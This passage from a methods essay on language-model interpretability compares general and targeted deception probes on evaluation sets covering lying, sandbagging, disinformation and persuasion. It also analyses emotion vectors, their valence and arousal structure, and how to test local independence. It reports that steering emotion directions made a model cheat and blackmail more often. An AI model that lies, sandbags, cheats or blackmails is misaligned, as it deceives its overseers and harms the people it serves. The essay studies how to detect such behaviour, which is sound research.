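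The clusters of deception probes need this kind of conditional check. The check supports the claim that the probe predicts behaviour, though it covers only one type of scenario and AI judges supplied the behaviour labels. Other nuisance variables may still matter. In a separate test where the model adopted different personas, reply length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama.

### The case for targeted probes

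Natarajan and colleagues could reply that shared nuisances don't matter much if targeted probes still work better than a general one. On all ten evaluation sets, at least one of their targeted probes beat the general probe:

| Evaluation set | General probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Repeating such a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
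| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |

Across all ten sets, the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. This gain overstates the likely benefit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results. The single probe that did best on separate validation data averaged only 0.721. But chance can't plausibly explain the improvement of 0.323 on known facts, because an AUROC based on about 200 replies has a standard error of about 0.04.

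Natarajan and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 16 synthetic datasets, one for each type of deception, where they knew in advance which probe should match. The matching probe beat the general one on 12 datasets. It ranked among the top three of the 16 probes on eight datasets, compared with an expected three if ranks were random. This is reasonable evidence that matching the probe to the type of deception matters. It doesn't show that the probes detect the types themselves, because a concealment probe might do well on the concealment dataset by detecting vague wording. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that features of the prompts unrelated to deception could explain the results.

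The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues is evidence for a more general detector. Its training data include yes-or-no questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, which separates truth from both compliance and likelihood. Its perfect results on those tests are therefore unsurprising, but it also had an AUROC of 0.976 on the role-play answers, which were not in its training data. However, all of these tests only measure how well the probe detects false statements. Evasion and partial truth can mislead without one, so a good falsehood detector might miss them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) includes experiments on fabrication and omission as distinct types of deception.

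Both sides could be right, since the probes may share one strong factor and still differ in useful ways. If two standardized scores correlate at 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so one probe could do much better than the other on a particular kind of lie.

The size of the shared part affects how much combining several specialised probes, as Natarajan and colleagues suggest, would help. Averaging ten equally accurate probes with unrelated errors would reduce the error variance by 90%. If their errors correlate at 0.9, it would fall by only 9%, and the combined score would still miss most of the lies that each probe misses.

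## Emotion vectors: what remains after valence and arousal?

Nobody knows how many latent variables lie behind deception scores, but psychologists have two strong candidates for emotions, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated the person feels. Anger and fear are unpleasant and high in arousal, while gloom is unpleasant and low in arousal. If valence and arousal were the only reason scores for different emotions rise and fall together, the scores would be locally independent once both were fixed.

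In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of 171 emotion concepts in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, and steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and made it cheat and blackmail more often. Several researchers have since repeated the analysis on other models. They agree that the directions differ mainly in valence, but that doesn't show what differences remain when valence is fixed.

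### The original study and its replications

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the method and repeats it on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, without naming the emotion. An emotion's vector is the model's average activation on the stories about it, minus the average over all 171 emotions. Hollowell then removed from these vectors the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogues.

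The first principal component is the direction along which the emotion vectors differ most. In Gemma, it accounts for 26.7% of the variance between vectors and runs from emotions such as "terrified" to ones such as "optimistic". The second component accounts for 13.4% and runs from "serene" to "outraged". Across the 45 emotions with human ratings from a 1977 study, positions on the first component correlate with rated valence at 0.72, and positions on the second correlate with rated arousal at 0.67. The correlations for Claude were 0.81 and 0.66.

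The arousal result was fragile. When Hollowell repeated the component analysis with only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation was 0.43. Hollowell therefore doesn't count the arousal axis as replicated. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell later found steady results for valence but not for arousal across six Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

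The correlation for arousal also depends on which model wrote the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write stories and then tested both models on both sets. The two models' highest arousal correlations were 0.41 and 0.45 on Gemma's stories, but 0.17 and 0.21 on Apertus's. These figures, like the paper's valence figures, come from the best of 31 or 40 layers, so they are somewhat higher than we should expect at a layer chosen in advance.

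In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images. They built vectors for six emotions in three models, using each of seven sources of stories, faces and scenes separately, which gave 21 sets.

| Study | Models | Emotions | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
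|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, replication | Gemma 2 27B, base | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell, follow-up | Six Gemma 2 models | 171 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Xing and colleagues | Three vision-language models | 6 | 0.47 to 0.98 (median 0.90) | Median 0.58 |

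The range in the last row is wide partly because each correlation uses only six emotions. With that few, an axis unrelated to valence would have a correlation of at least 0.47 in absolute value about a third of the time, but at least 0.90 less than 2% of the time.

### Similar vectors and correlated scores

These correlations describe how emotion *vectors* are arranged. Like the angle between two probes, this arrangement stays the same whichever texts the model reads, so it can't show whether the *scores* are locally independent.

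For example, suppose an activation consists of three numbers: valence, V; x, which rises with signs of fear; and y, which rises with signs of anger. The fear vector is (−1, 1, 0) and the anger vector is (−1, 0, 1), so the fear score is −V + x and the anger score is −V + y. All three numbers have a variance of 1, and V is unrelated to the other two. In one collection of texts, x and y are also unrelated, but in another, where scenes often have one character shouting and another cowering, they correlate at 0.40.

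| Texts | Cosine of the vectors | Correlation of the scores | Correlation with valence fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y unrelated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| x and y correlated | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Removing valence from the vectors wouldn't distinguish the two collections. In both, the vectors would become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of zero, although the scores are locally independent in only one.

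In Hollowell's replication, the first two components account for about 40% of the variance between emotion vectors, and the third for another 11.6%. If what remains of each vector after the first two components were unrelated to the others and about equally large, each later component would account for only about 0.4%. So the vectors seem to share at least one more dimension. Some of it may be arousal, because a combination of the second and third components correlates with arousal at 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the second alone.

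Hollowell also made the closest published comparison to the test we need, by correlating emotion scores across 831,703 tokens of ordinary text. Across all 14,535 pairs of emotions, these correlations closely matched the cosines between vectors (r = 0.907). This is good evidence that the arrangement of the vectors isn't just a product of Claude's stories. It doesn't test local independence, because valence and arousal varied freely from token to token. There could also be sizeable exceptions to the match. If the score correlations had a standard deviation of 0.30 across pairs, predictions from the cosines would typically be off by about 0.13. The exceptions Hollowell found were concentrated among unpleasant, low-arousal emotions with similar meanings, which have similar vectors but tend to occur one at a time in running text.

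*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) compares emotion concepts, rather than texts, with valence held fixed. It studies dominance, roughly a sense of being in control, which correlated with valence at 0.96 over 27 emotions. With valence removed, anger and disgust had higher dominance than fear and nervousness. Dominance might therefore be a third variable to hold fixed when comparing anger with fear.

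Two arXiv searches in December 2026 found no study that correlates emotion scores across texts while holding valence and arousal fixed. The test would take fairly few resources to run.

### Choosing the texts and the unit

The analyst first needs texts that were not used to build the vectors. Each vector is an average over its own emotion's stories, so its scores on those stories partly reflect how it was built. Emotions also occur together in more natural combinations in ordinary texts, though the choice of texts can affect the result. Xing and colleagues found that changing the source of the stories or images altered the relationships among the six emotions more than changing the model did. With one collection of face photographs, disgust was unusually close to happiness.

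The natural unit of analysis is a whole document, with each emotion's score averaged over the document's tokens. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so treating them as separate observations greatly exaggerates the evidence. The 831,703 tokens in Hollowell's comparison came from 723 documents. Chance would move a correlation by about 0.001 if the tokens were independent, but by about 0.04 if each document in effect contributes one observation.

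Single tokens can also make scores agree for reasons unrelated to emotion. Hollowell found that 53% of the vectors' highest-scoring tokens were numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words. Eight of ten vectors for joyful emotions scored highest on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for someone's name. Random directions showed this pattern even more often, so the problem isn't specific to emotion vectors, but it would create residual correlations that don't reflect emotion.

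### Estimating valence and arousal

The analyst then needs a valence and an arousal value for every document. Human ratings are the best source, because readers don't share the network's errors. The EmoBank corpus and a collection of Facebook posts have such ratings, and *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) compares these ratings with scores from concept vectors.

Without ratings, the analyst could estimate valence from the network's other emotion scores. That estimate must exclude the pair being tested, to avoid the negative bias that affects Q3. It must also exclude close synonyms. Hollowell's vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so a valence estimate that includes "scared" effectively includes "afraid".

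Another weakness of this method is that every score comes from the same activation. If all the emotion scores respond to a text's formality, the valence estimate will too, and holding that estimate fixed will hide some of the dependence the analyst is looking for. Arousal is especially hard to estimate from activations. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), projections of single words correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Arousal probably depends more on context, so estimates from whole documents may be more accurate.

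### A worked example

The analyst regresses each emotion score on valence and arousal and correlates what is left over. With valence alone, the residual correlation is

r = (r₁₂ − r₁ᵥr₂ᵥ) / √((1 − r₁ᵥ²)(1 − r₂ᵥ²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, and r₁ᵥ and r₂ᵥ are their correlations with valence.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the anger and fear scores correlate at 0.60, and each correlates with valence at 0.70 in size. (Both correlations are really negative, since anger and fear are unpleasant, but the product is the same.) Valence then explains a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and the residual correlation is

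(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22.

Now suppose each score also correlates with arousal at 0.30, and arousal is unrelated to valence in these texts. Arousal explains another 0.09, so the residual correlation falls to 0.02 / 0.42 = 0.05, which means arousal accounted for most of the link between anger and fear that remained after controlling for valence.

The analyst would need a good measure of arousal to find this out. If the arousal estimates correlated with true arousal at only 0.23, as the word projections did with human ratings, controlling for them would reduce the residual correlation only from 0.22 to 0.21. A study could easily report that anger and fear remain related "after controlling for valence and arousal" when it had barely controlled for arousal.

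The way researchers build the vectors also affects the result. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compares each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven. The eight vectors then add up to zero, apart from differences in length, so any seven of a text's scores determine the eighth. The same is true of the residuals after regression, so they have the same kind of negative bias as Q3, with an average correlation of about −1/7 = −0.14. The average would be −0.20 for Xing and colleagues' six emotions, but is only −0.006 for 171 emotions.

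Comparing each emotion with neutral texts would avoid this constraint. However, each vector would need its own sample of neutral texts, because sharing a sample could add a common error to the vectors, as a shared prompt wrapper can.

### A false alarm from noisy ratings

Errors in the valence ratings can create a residual correlation between scores that are locally independent. Suppose the two scores again correlate with true valence at 0.70, but correlate with each other at 0.49. Valence then explains all of the correlation between them, so the true residual correlation is zero.

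The analyst has only ratings, with a reliability of 0.80, so 20% of their variance is error. Each score's correlation with the ratings is 0.70 × √0.80 = 0.63, and the ratings explain a correlation of only 0.49 × 0.80 = 0.39. The residual correlation is

(0.49 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.098 / 0.608 = 0.16.

More documents won't remove this false alarm, because it isn't due to chance. At a reliability of 0.90 the false residual would be 0.09, and at 0.70 it would be 0.22.

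That last figure equals the residual in the first example, so that example is less convincing than it looked. Suppose the valence ratings behind its 0.70 correlations have a reliability of 0.80. Each score's correlation with true valence would then be 0.70 / √0.80 = 0.78. Valence would explain a correlation of 0.61 between the scores, slightly more than the observed 0.60, and the corrected residual would be −0.03.

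This correction assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the scores. It also needs a good estimate of reliability, which the analyst can get by splitting the raters into two groups and comparing their averages. The other remedy is to hire more raters, but raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 2.25 times as many.

### Thresholds and resampling

As with Q3, the analyst can set a threshold by simulating data that satisfy local independence. The simulation should keep the fitted effects of valence and arousal, give each emotion score its own independent noise, centre the scores in the same way as the real ones, and add realistic errors to the ratings. In the false-alarm example, the simulated residuals would cluster around 0.16, not zero, so an observed value of 0.16 would be typical.

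With 2,000 documents and perfect ratings, a residual correlation of about 0.04 would be unusual for one pair chosen in advance, but the largest correlation among all 14,535 pairs would have to reach about 0.10 to be unusual.

To get confidence intervals, the analyst can resample whole documents with replacement many times and repeat the full calculation each time. If several documents share an author or a topic, the analyst should resample authors or topics instead. *Don't Ask* resamples its 100 conversation topics.

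### Following up a flagged pair

Near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" should fail the test for local independence, because their scores should agree more closely than valence and arousal predict. A failure is more interesting for a pair such as anger and fear, because it could mean either that the texts contain both emotions or that one score is responding to the other emotion.

Edits can help here, as they did with restaurant reviews. In a scene with a furious father and a frightened child, a writer could make the child calm and leave the father's anger unchanged. A good anger score should barely change. But calming the child also makes the scene more pleasant and less aroused, and the anger score may respond to that. A comparison edit would replace the child's fear with another unpleasant, high-arousal emotion, such as disgust. If the anger score drops when the child becomes calm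 but not when the child becomes disgusted, it is probably responding to valence or arousal in general.

The situation may be the omitted variable. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the published results fit two explanations equally well. The vectors may track emotions that influence what the model does, or they may reflect how a richer representation of the situation happens to fall along human emotional dimensions. Under the second explanation, an eviction notice could raise the anger, fear and shame scores together, whatever the tenant feels. The original design combines every topic with every emotion, so an analyst could check this by writing new stories on the same plan and correlating the residuals only among stories with the same topic.

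Vocabulary is another possible explanation. Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma's fixed token embeddings, without running any of the network's layers, and the first component still correlated with human valence at 0.48. Much of the similarity between emotions is therefore present in the words alone. If angry and frightened characters both "tremble", the anger and fear scores may rise together because of that word.

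### Self-reports as a second method

Measuring fear without a probe could show whether a residual correlation between the anger and fear probes comes from the probes themselves. Suppose the two probes share an error because they were built from the same stories. The anger probe should then be unrelated to the separate measure of fear once valence and arousal are held fixed. If the two emotions do occur together, the anger probe should still correlate with that measure.

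In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a set of criteria. Two methods should agree when they measure the same trait, and that agreement should be stronger than the correlations between different traits, whether those traits are measured by different methods or the same one. The second requirement is much harder to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the criteria to six personality facets of simulated users. The methods agreed significantly in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% met all the criteria.

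*Don't Ask*, first posted in March 2026 and since revised, compares probe readings with language models' ratings of their own states. The study trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models and followed each model through 100 conversations. After every reply, it asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation.

Probe scores from before the question were only weakly associated with the model's ratings. When a probe score rose by one standard deviation, the matching rating rose by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the state. The association was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, when the study read the probe at the token where the model was about to give its rating.

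Even then, the ratings were not specific to their own probes. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and picking one of the four probes at random would give about 8. When the comparison took the sizes of the associations into account, the matching probes did do better than chance (p = 0.013). But in Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating was more strongly associated with the interest probe (0.77) than with the wellbeing probe (0.10).

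The second method still helped explain the correlations between ratings. Ratings of different states correlated at an average of 0.23, while the probe scores correlated at −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. This difference suggests that the ratings correlate because of something other than a link between the four states, perhaps a general tendency to give high or low numbers. These correlations control for the turn in the conversation but not for valence or arousal, so they don't test local independence either.

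Self-reports have two more weaknesses as a check on probes. Asking for a rating shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. The rating also comes from the same activation as the later probe score, so the two may agree partly because the probe detects the number the model is about to give.

For emotions in ordinary texts, ratings from readers would be a better second method. They could rate anger and fear separately, and the analyst could then check whether texts with high anger scores also get high fear ratings from readers when valence and arousal are held fixed. One group of readers should rate fear and another should rate valence and arousal, so that a single reader's mistakes don't affect both sets of ratings.
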